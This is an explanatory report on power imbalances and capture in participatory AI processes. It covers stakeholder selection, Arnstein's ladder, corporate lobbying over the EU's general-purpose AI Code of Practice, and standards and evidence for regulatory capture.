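# Power imbalance and capture in participatory AI, and when developers should collect input before deciding

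## What is a participatory AI process, and who decides what in it?

Participatory AI is a way of building and governing AI in which people outside the development team influence decisions about a system. These people may be its users, workers whose jobs it changes, people it makes judgements about, or organisations that represent any of these groups. A participatory process is the organised means by which they do this, such as a series of workshops, a vote, a seat on an oversight board or a formal channel for complaints. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the system or be affected by it. The term "developers" covers those who build the system and run the process, as well as public bodies that commission a system from someone else.

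*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory projects. It includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which affected people, community representatives or frontline staff could influence decisions. This definition excludes user testing that gives participants no influence over decisions.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran one of the better-known examples, Collective Constitutional AI, in which it asked members of the public to help choose written principles to steer a language model. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) describes how a representative sample of 1,000 US adults voted on candidate principles and could submit their own. Principles that drew high consensus went into the ruleset, which Anthropic then used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for some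 outputs over others. The participants had a real say over the text, but little say over whether Anthropic built the model or what other data it used, and no guarantee that a principle they voted for would change the model's behaviour.

### Origins in workplace design

The practice goes back to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when computers were entering offices and factories. Researchers there wanted workers to help design the systems they would have to use. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a wider programme of "workplace democracy", which aimed to give workers more control over wages and the allocation of tasks. One strand, the Collective Resource Approach, spread knowledge about new technology among workers so that their unions could bargain over it. This is an important difference from someone answering an online survey about a chatbot, who usually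 has nobody to bargain for them.

Large US corporations that made office technology took up participatory design in the same period for a different reason. Involving end users in design gave them better products faster and at lower cost. Birhane and colleagues point out that this kind of participation did not need to benefit the participants.

Both motives are still present in AI. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) call them instrumental (participation produces a better outcome) and normative (including the people affected is the right thing to do). They analysed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 projects aimed to improve the user experience, and 52 aimed to bring the system closer to stakeholders' preferences and values. Only eight aimed to have stakeholders shape the system's purpose.

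### The three stages of an AI system

Which decisions outsiders can influence depends on when they get involved. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment.

In the design stage, the developers formulate the problem, review what others have done about it, and find, clean and explore the data. Questions at this stage include whether the problem needs AI at all and whose records go into the dataset.

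In the middle, technical stage, development, the developers turn the problem into a task that a machine can learn, choose a type of model, and select the features, the pieces of information in the data that the model will rely on. They also choose a metric, which defines what counts as an error. These technical choices often carry a judgement about people. For example, a facial recognition system needs a similarity score above which it reports a match. Delhi Police used 80%. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper of case studies under the same main title, calls that figure arbitrary. A lower threshold would produce more false matches, and the people harmed by them are not the ones who set the threshold.

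Deployment begins when the system goes into use. It includes risk assessment, rules about liability, monitoring, and channels for feedback and complaints. In practice, the stages overlap, since developers may retrain or rework a system after release when the law, the data or the population it serves changes.

Outsiders seldom take part in the middle stage, when the model is developed and trained. Mushkani found participation most often at problem formulation, evaluation and governance, and less often at model development or training. Of the 80 projects Delgado and colleagues studied, eight let stakeholders give input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. The two studies give different impressions of the beginning of the process, where Mushkani found plenty of participation and Delgado and colleagues found very little. This is likely because Mushkani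 included only projects with evidence that participants had influence, while Delgado and colleagues included research papers that reported using participatory techniques.

### Five choices, and who makes them

Whoever runs a participatory AI process has to decide who to invite, what to ask them, at which stage to ask, how to collect their input, and how to combine it. Developers normally make all five decisions.

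Project leads identified and chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined. In 47 of them, the leads went by people's presumed backgrounds and recruited whoever was at hand or volunteered. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". In six projects, the leads instead built relationships with community groups, which then helped decide who should take part.

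The developers also decide what is open for discussion. All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the user interface, and none let them rule out AI as a solution. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a project that dropped AI after the first workshop would probably not have produced a paper on AI design. Still, stakeholders have much less influence when they are asked how a system should explain its outputs than when they are asked whether it should exist.

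Participation mostly came after the developers had fixed the system's scope and purpose. Of the 80 projects, 68 used methods such as surveys, interviews, role-play and storyboards to elicit preferences or values, and 57 of those 68 engaged stakeholders only once. None of the 80 involved stakeholders early in discussing how the participatory process itself should work.

The last choice is how to collate the input, which means combining what people said into something the developers can act on, whether by voting, by consensus or by sorting it into categories. This choice is the hardest to observe, and Jauhar and colleagues found little written about it. They cite a study of urban planners who had trouble explaining what they did with citizens' input. The study's researchers called the planners' handling of it a "black box". Even a vote leaves room for discretion. In Anthropic's exercise, somebody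 had to decide how much agreement a principle needed to be included.

Managers, sponsors and laws also limit what developers can decide. The researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed described performance targets set by senior management, sponsors who expected a place in the process, and legal rules that kept some affected people (children, in one case) from having any say. A project lead may draw up the list of participants after a funder or manager has already decided most of it.

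### Arnstein's ladder

The usual scale for judging how much say people have comes from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranked US programmes for poor city neighbourhoods by how far citizens could determine the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of those programmes, Model Cities, and was critical of how participation worked there. The ladder has eight rungs in three groups.

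| Group | Rungs, from the bottom up | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy | Attend while officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear, be heard and advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate, hold a majority of seats, or manage the programme |

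Arnstein gives an example of informing from Providence, Rhode Island. Elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white noticed that four of six planned playgrounds were going to the white district. A city official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most of the residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents overcharged by local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein still classes Denver as consultation, which is a form of tokenism, because nothing obliged the planners to listen.

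Much of participatory AI seems to sit on the same middle rungs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many initiatives there, including user surveys and one-off consultations that give participants no enforceable right to influence anything. Delgado and colleagues likewise found that most projects consult stakeholders on narrow points and don't let them make key decisions.

Arnstein warned that the ladder is a simplification, since the real world might have 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The second caveat matters for AI because the ladder ranks how much power the organisers give up but leaves out how unevenly participants share it. A software vendor and a hospital patient on the same advisory board would be on the same rung, even if the vendor had more influence over the board's decisions.

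### Terms for influence and its abuse

Describing inequality among participants requires four more terms. Power is the ability to impose one's will on others, for example through money, office, data or the threat to walk away. Legitimacy is a claim to influence that even the people affected by it can accept as justified. Urgency is how pressing a claim is, given the harm or permanent loss that delay would cause. Jauhar and colleagues take these three terms from a 1997 article on stakeholder theory by the management scholar Ronald Mitchell and others. Expertise is knowledge that bears on the decision, whether technical or gained from living with the consequences.

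In one case that Parthasarathy and colleagues work through, a hospital wants a language model to write its discharge summaries, and different groups have different attributes. Doctors have power because they make the clinical decisions, and legitimacy because they know medicine. Patients have urgent claims and could be harmed by mistakes. The funders are listed only because they have power.

Three more terms describe ways a process can go wrong, illustrated here with invented details about the same hospital. Capture means that a powerful party's influence makes a process serve that party's interest at the expense of the people it was meant to serve. It would occur if the vendor used its hold over the hospital to have a safety check dropped, and patients suffered from the resulting errors. Co-optation means using a process or its participants to lend legitimacy to aims that are not theirs,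 as when the hospital advertises its patient panel to win support for a sale of records that the panel never wanted. Tokenism, also called participation-washing, means consulting people without letting their input affect the decision, as when the hospital surveys its patients and ignores their answers. This definition is narrower than Arnstein's and would not apply to the Denver planners. A process can suffer from all three at once, but tokenism can result from a developer's indifference alone, without a powerful outsider.

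### The Vidhi–CeRAI paper and its decision sieve

Jauhar and colleagues propose a three-step procedure for participation. They worked at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an independent Indian legal research think tank, and the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, an engineering institute.

1. Identify the stakeholders, using four criteria: power, legitimacy, urgency, and the harm that the system could do to them.
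2. Assign the stakeholders to stages of the system's life. As a default the authors suggest an "hourglass", with wide participation at the start and the end and mostly technical experts in the middle. They borrow the shape from the political theorist Jon Elster's work on how countries write constitutions, and they allow exceptions for claims that cannot wait.
3. Collate the input at the end of each stage, by voting or by building consensus and sorting what people said.

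Their "decision sieve" repeats these steps at every decision that calls for participation. The stakeholders are pictured as a mesh that a decision must pass through before it is final. The developers work out which groups a decision concerns, give each group the relevant information in a form it can use, and collate the replies. They carry the result into the next decision, which may involve different stakeholders.

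Parthasarathy and colleagues show how the sieve would work for facial recognition in policing. Lawmakers, civil society groups and representatives of the affected population would consider whether the police should use the technology at all. Civil society, the police and the company that supplies the system would then choose the training data. A question such as what counts as a match could pass through the sieve several times. The researchers describe the demonstration as conceptual and leave testing in a real police force or hospital to future research.

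Both papers assume that the groups in the mesh can deal with one another on tolerable terms. Jauhar and colleagues know that often they cannot, and they make three claims about it:

- Powerful stakeholders will always find a way into the process, whatever the selection criteria.
- Power should count last when developers decide who takes part at which stage, after urgency and expertise. A powerful stakeholder who has an urgent claim or relevant knowledge should get priority for that reason only.
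- Where power among the participants is very unequal, a vote may turn out badly, and it may make sense for the developers to gather all the input first and then use their own judgement about what to incorporate.

The authors give each claim a few sentences and support none of them with a case or citation. They themselves doubt that the second will hold in practice, because powerful stakeholders "will have more control over the overall process". Under the third, the decision goes back to the developers, who in most projects have already chosen the participants and the questions.

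## How do powerful stakeholders get into the process and steer it?

Jauhar and colleagues expect powerful stakeholders to get into any participatory process, but they don't explain how. One way is through the criteria that Jauhar and colleagues themselves use to select stakeholders. Following Mitchell, they treat anyone who has at least two of power, legitimacy and urgency as an important stakeholder, and they count technical knowledge as a source of legitimacy. A large technology company has power and can nearly always point to technical knowledge, so developers who apply these criteria faithfully will invite it.

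A powerful participant can then steer the process in several ways, some of them before it opens. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to write rules for AI, probably because lobbying governments leaves more of a public record than a workshop inside a company does. In these cases, a public body runs the process and AI companies participate. A software vendor or funder could steer a smaller project, such as the hospital example, in the same ways, but this is much less well documented.

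### What experts on AI policy report

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI (models with many different uses). They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, four of them with people in the EU or the UK. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops such models. They showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which mattered most.

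| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying at private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or promoting researchers whom policymakers listen to |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding some facts and publicising others |
| Status | 7 | Trading on technical reputation or social prestige |
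| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring content, co-hosting events, building ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money to candidates, or offering officials speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | Submitting more material than officials can assess |

These counts show the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important after the experts had seen a list. They don't measure how often companies use each channel or how well it works, and company staff might have given a different account. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

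A later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news articles instead of interviews. It listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Influence over public debate and expert knowledge was one of the two most common categories, which fits the interviews. The other, evasion of the law, had come up much less in the interviews. It included contentious readings of copyright and privacy rules. Both teams were looking for capture, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if one had started from a different question.

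### Setting the agenda

A stakeholder who shapes the question influences the process before other participants join. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a policy executive at a European think tank, thought the period before a draft exists might be the most important, because the framing determines what the draft will look like.

Companies can set the agenda by hosting workshops for officials on which harms from AI deserve attention, and by publishing their own safety practices. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, for example, sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. An official who has to write rules quickly may take such a document as a starting point. Companies can also influence the agenda through what they measure. An AI ethics researcher complained in an interview that companies treat the demographic variety of the people in generated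 text and images as the main test of ethics, which draws attention away from jobs and economic inequality. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial, so agenda-setting is not always harmful.

Developers set the agenda of a participatory project by choosing which decisions to leave open. Suppose a vendor sells a hospital a language model a month before the first patient workshop. The patients can still discuss how a discharge summary should look, but the hospital has already decided that a machine will write it. Stakeholders could not rule out AI in any of the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied.

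### Private access, staff and time

Public meetings usually have rules about who speaks and for how long, but in a private meeting nobody else hears the argument, so nobody can rebut it. Wei and colleagues cite a count that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026) summarises a more recent count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In that count, business groups had 84% of the 2025 meetings with 13 Commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules, and civil society organisations had 7.8%. These Commissioners may not be typical of the whole Commission.

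Powerful stakeholders gain access partly through social pressure. An expert at a research organisation told Wei and colleagues that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Former officials also bring their contacts to lobbying. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Trade associations can also present a position as an industry consensus even when their largest members largely decided it.

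Staff and time matter even where access is formally equal. CEN and CENELEC, the private European bodies that set technical standards for products, are writing standards to put parts of the AI Act into practice. Anyone who wants to influence a standard has to follow long technical discussions, which is easier for a company that can assign an engineer to them than for a charity with two employees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) describes such bodies as "historically dominated by industry". That dominance matters more now that, as the group points out, the EU uses such standards for fundamental rights and fairness as well as for subjects like machine safety.

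### Technical information and the experts who supply it

AI companies know more about their systems than any regulator or participant. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies using this advantage by disclosing little about their training data and publicising their most responsible projects. OpenAI, for example, released less information about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Companies can also steer a discussion toward technical questions. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating military strategy with the army using the army's own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing".

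The same problem arises when developers explain a system to participants. Jauhar and colleagues note that an end user can't contribute much if all they get is an F1 score. This is a common measure of accuracy that combines recall, the share of true cases that a system finds, with precision, the share of its alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

When a vendor explains screening tools to patients, the vendor chooses which errors to mention. Suppose one tool finds 90% of the patients who have a disease, and 60% of its alerts are correct. A second tool finds only 60% of those patients, but 90% of its alerts are correct. Both have an F1 score of 0.72, although the second misses four times as many sick people. Patients would probably have strong views on which tool to use, but only if somebody tells them about the difference.

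Independent experts could fill the gap, but many depend on the industry for funding or for the computing power to study large models. Companies can find "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", as the same former staffer put it, and give them a professorship or a seat on an advisory board, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. This is hard to detect because it changes only whose views officials hear, and every expert involved may be sincere.

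Better disclosure would help a little. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a 2024 proposal for science-based AI policy for not disclosing the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Birhane, Angius and colleagues report that large technology companies are major sponsors of leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one where they presented their paper. Their paper shows that industry money does not stop people from publishing criticism, although it may affect how much criticism there is.

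### Threatening to walk away

Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant in the United States. But in a voluntary process, the threat to leave can be very effective. If the organisers need a company's data, computing power or signature, the company may get concessions just by saying it is unsure about taking part. This works as long as the organisers would lose more from its departure than the company would.

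Ordinary participants can threaten to leave too, but they usually have to organise first. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed a volunteer moderator on a platform whose content AI companies use to train language models. She objected to this use, but could only withdraw her work by leaving a community she cared about. The platform could presumably manage without her, but would find it harder to manage without thousands of moderators. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit once made over 8,000 of its forums private in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms.

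### Shaping what seems thinkable

The last route is the hardest to observe, because nobody has to argue against an option that everyone in the room believes is impossible.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for beliefs of this kind in about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, which a Judiciary Committee subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found that both industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies need freedom to develop it so that American values prevail over China's.

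Some of the claims became stronger when they were repeated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do this yet. At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of "enormously productive uses" of AI and gave curing cancer as an example, without Altman's qualification.

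The belief in inevitability bore more directly on policy. Blumenthal mentioned that some experts wanted a pause in AI development, but said he did not think one would happen. Two witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal could set a pause aside as unrealistic without saying whether it would be a good idea.

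Leach's study is good evidence that senators and companies shared assumptions that favoured light regulation, but much weaker evidence about who persuaded whom. Leach quotes William Dally, of the chip company Nvidia, saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The senators and the people they invited may simply have shared a common American view of technology. The industry's share of the witnesses is also uncertain, because Leach gives a total of 21 witnesses in one place and "ten of sixteen" from industry in another, and classes Bengio, a university professor, as partly industry.

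Prestige probably helps these assumptions spread. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that politicians deferred to technology executives because of the executives' social standing. One said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and claim that only "the builders" understand AI. Executives can thus present their power as technical expertise, although some of them do have knowledge that officials need.

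### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in 2024 and 2025 involved several of these routes. The AI Act sets out duties for companies that provide such models, with additional duties where a model could carry "systemic" risks because it is very capable or widely used. The code spells out these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law.

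The European Commission's AI Office ran the process, and independent experts chaired the working groups and drafted the text. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They could comment during the working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The Commission also invited the model providers to separate workshops with the chairs because it considered the providers the "main addressees" of the Code.

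*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl in April 2025, describes how this worked in practice. It draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and some of their sources are anonymous, so this is one side's account. The Commission had not replied to their questions before publication.

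The campaigners counted nearly 400 approved organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up almost half of the list for the providers' workshops. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the campaigners' sources, did not receive the minutes. In the ordinary meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool where other participants could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during a meeting.

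A voting system like this favours people who can coordinate, and participants had no full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, of the European Writers' Council, wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society organisations often had only one or two people following the whole process, and the deadline to request a speaking slot on a document sometimes passed before they had seen it. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

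There was also a dispute over who handled the input. The AI Office hired three outside organisations to support the drafting, and insiders told the campaigners that these consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. One, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking a conflict-of-interest complaint to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management whom they consulted said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The groups did not show that the consultants had omitted or distorted anything, but participants had no easy way to check how their comments were summarised.

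#### The change to the discrimination risk

The clearest example of a change that companies wanted concerns discrimination. The second draft, from December 2024, included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess and mitigate. Google and Microsoft used identical words in their lobbying papers to argue that it should be optional. The third draft, from March 2025, made it optional.

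The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) confirms that the third draft put discrimination and privacy on the optional list. It attributes the change to the drafters' apparently narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk was systemic only if a model's advanced capabilities caused it. The drafters might have reached this reading themselves, or the companies might have persuaded them. The identical wording suggests that two competitors coordinated their positions or copied from a common source, but it doesn't show why the drafters agreed. The narrow reading was open to challenge, since the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risk.

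In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), civil society organisations warned that the change could let a provider refuse to give companies building on its model any information about optional risks it had not selected. Members of the European Parliament who wrote to the Commission called the reinterpretation of the Act "dangerous, undemocratic", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

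#### Were the companies outnumbered?

Google, however, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly describes the working groups as led by members of civil society and calls the draft overly prescriptive.

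The providers had regular meetings with the people writing the text, while most other organisations were competing for ten questions. Google had a point about headcount, since there were roughly ten other organisations for every provider, but headcount is a poor guide to influence when access differs so much.

There is a good case for giving companies some separate access, because they have to carry out the tests the Code calls for and know which are feasible and what they would cost. Wei and colleagues likewise regard some industry participation in policy as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, suggested that the arrangement could count as a compromise, as the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. These arguments support private workshops on how to test a model for discrimination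 much more than private workshops on whether discrimination is serious enough to test for, since the people it harms have at least as much to contribute to that second question.

The companies could also threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government added to the pressure with a letter against the Code. An anonymous civil society representative thought the organisers would concede enough to get the companies to sign, because the Code would be "a joke" without them.

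Civil society groups could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others worried that their presence helped to legitimise the result, but they stayed because they expected an even weaker text without them.

#### The final text and its position in 2026

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety chapter, providers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on this list, though providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, which leaves them considerable discretion. On copyright, the European Parliamentary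 Research Service (2025) lists five measures, including respecting authors' opt-outs when collecting web data.

Technology businesses and their customers had also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission refused at the time.

The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the Code in August 2025. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that several of the largest companies signed. Meta refused, as it had threatened to, despite the concessions.

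In 2026 the Code remains a voluntary way to comply with binding rules. The rules have applied since August 2025, with a two-year grace period for models that were already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. Lobbying has meanwhile moved on to the legislation itself. A company that dislikes the outcome of one process can often afford to lobby again in another. The Commission proposed changes to the EU's data protection and AI rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* (2026) compares these proposals with the technology companies' lobbying positions.

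### What keeps weaker stakeholders out

Weaker stakeholders would face obstacles even if no powerful company took part. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers (people who supply, label or moderate data for AI). All of them had some influence on AI systems without a direct contract with one. Ajmani and colleagues argue that meaningful participation requires people first to be informed, then to consent, and then to have agency, which means being able to shape the result.

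Many people can't ask to take part in the process because they don't know they are helping to build an AI system. Fiona, a paid content moderator, did not realise that her work was training one. Sabrina did know, but said that her fellow moderators weren't thinking about it.

Workers also often consent without fully knowing what they are agreeing to. Fiona's employer showed her sample material before she took the job and told her it might be slightly challenging. She then had to watch graphic videos of the war in her home country and could not opt out of that part of the work. Katie, who used to label data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, said most workers skip long consent forms because "time is money". A participatory process that sends out long drafts for comment has the same problem, because people paid by the task lose income while reading them, whereas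 lobbyists read them as part of their job.

Even well-meaning developers struggle to reach people when a project is large. Maddie, a researcher who trains models on public datasets, saw no way to get consent from everyone whose writing they contained. She published articles to inform people instead, but could not tell whether the right people read them. In smaller projects the difficulty is more often trust. Sean, who was designing AI tools with farmers, found that they feared the technology would disrupt their way of working, and he brought in agricultural advisers as go-betweens. Spencer, who develops AI for public services, wanted longer project timelines because building relationships with the people affected takes so much time.

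Some of those who are shut out become activists, as Katie did, but this takes yet more of their time and energy. Ajmani and colleagues recruited their interviewees through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so the interviewees were probably better informed and connected than most people in their position. With only 12 interviewees, the study can identify kinds of obstacle but can't measure how common each one is.

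Falen, a data worker who labelled therapy sessions for a mental health company, had a much better experience. The company let her refuse a session that was too distressing and gave her another one instead. It had hired her for her clinical expertise, which probably gave her more leverage than a moderator who is easy to replace.

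## When does influence amount to capture, and how strong is the evidence?

The companies that lobbied over the EU Code of Practice got some of what they asked for, but that alone doesn't prove capture. Powerful stakeholders are sometimes right, and sometimes they want the same thing as everyone else. For example, if a hospital's software vendor and the patients both want a longer trial before launch, agreeing to the vendor's request also gives the patients what they want.

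Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people diagnose capture far too readily. In their analogy, if a murder victim had quarrelled with his son a few days earlier, the police should look into the son, but the quarrel wouldn't be enough to convict him. One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that regulated the railroads to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter records only a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome, so it doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

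Knowing who gained from a rule doesn't establish capture either, because nearly every rule moves money from some people to others and so has winners. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter adds that an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes because the industry's interest happens to coincide with the public's.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should take three steps:

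1. Say what the public interest required. This account has to be specific enough that somebody else could show it to be wrong.
2. Show that the policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the interest of the industry.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most allegations fail at the third step, often because the accuser offers a motive instead of evidence of action. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of airlines comes closest to meeting the standard of any American case, but even there they consider proof of the third step elusive.

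Suppose the hospital planned to have a doctor check every discharge summary that the language model wrote, but dropped the check after a meeting with the vendor. For the first step, an accuser could point to the project's stated aim of giving patients accurate summaries. For the second, they would need to show that more errors reached patients without the check. For the third, they would need something like an email in which the vendor threatened to withdraw a discount unless the hospital dropped the check. If the hospital dropped it because the doctors had no time, this would not be capture by the vendor, even though the patients would be just as badly off.

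Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak when an industry's influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule. It is strong when the public would do better to abolish the rule or start again. Evidence that a vendor skewed one decision is therefore a poor argument for scrapping a whole participatory process.

This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss real cases. The shared assumptions that Leach found in the US Senate hearings would count as capture only if companies had deliberately spread them for their own benefit and the public had been harmed as a result. There is also no agreed way to measure capture, and too few auditors could do so without bias, according to an article in ProMarket. Such a high standard makes sense for a public accusation, but less so for developers deciding whether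 to take an easy precaution, because the damage would be done by the time they had proof.

### Evidence from US rulemaking

US federal agencies keep unusually good records of who asked for what. An agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Researchers can then compare the proposal, the comments and the final rule.

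Early studies found little sign that business dominated rulemaking. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) describes a 1998 study of eight rules by the political scientist Marissa Martino Golden. She found that agencies resisted major changes, and that the changes they did make tended to favour a proposal's supporters over its critics.

A larger study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules. Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. These rules had attracted little public attention, which may partly explain why the results differ from Golden's. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention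 to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) used 40 rules and 1,444 comments to show that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups.

This is better evidence of influence than of capture. A company influences a rule as much by getting an unworkable deadline corrected as by getting a safety limit weakened, but only the weakened limit harms anyone.

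#### Contacts before the proposal

Wagner and colleagues studied the period before an agency publishes a proposed rule for comment. Agencies try to have the rule nearly finished by then, because a court may require a new round of comments if they change the proposal too much afterward. The researchers examined the files on 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution from industry. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA had on average 84 informal contacts with industry, 9 with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Formal requests for information accounted for another 86 written communications with industry per rule.

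The comment period was only slightly less lopsided. Industry sent 81% of the comments, and public interest groups sent none on about half of the rules. Commenters raised 22 significant issues on an average rule. The EPA made changes in response to 13 of them, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

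The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, objects in *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* that the EPA had to learn about these industries because the standards depend on what the best-performing plants achieve. This is a good explanation for the 86 communications that followed formal requests, but a weaker one for the 84 informal contacts, and it doesn't explain why public interest groups had so few.

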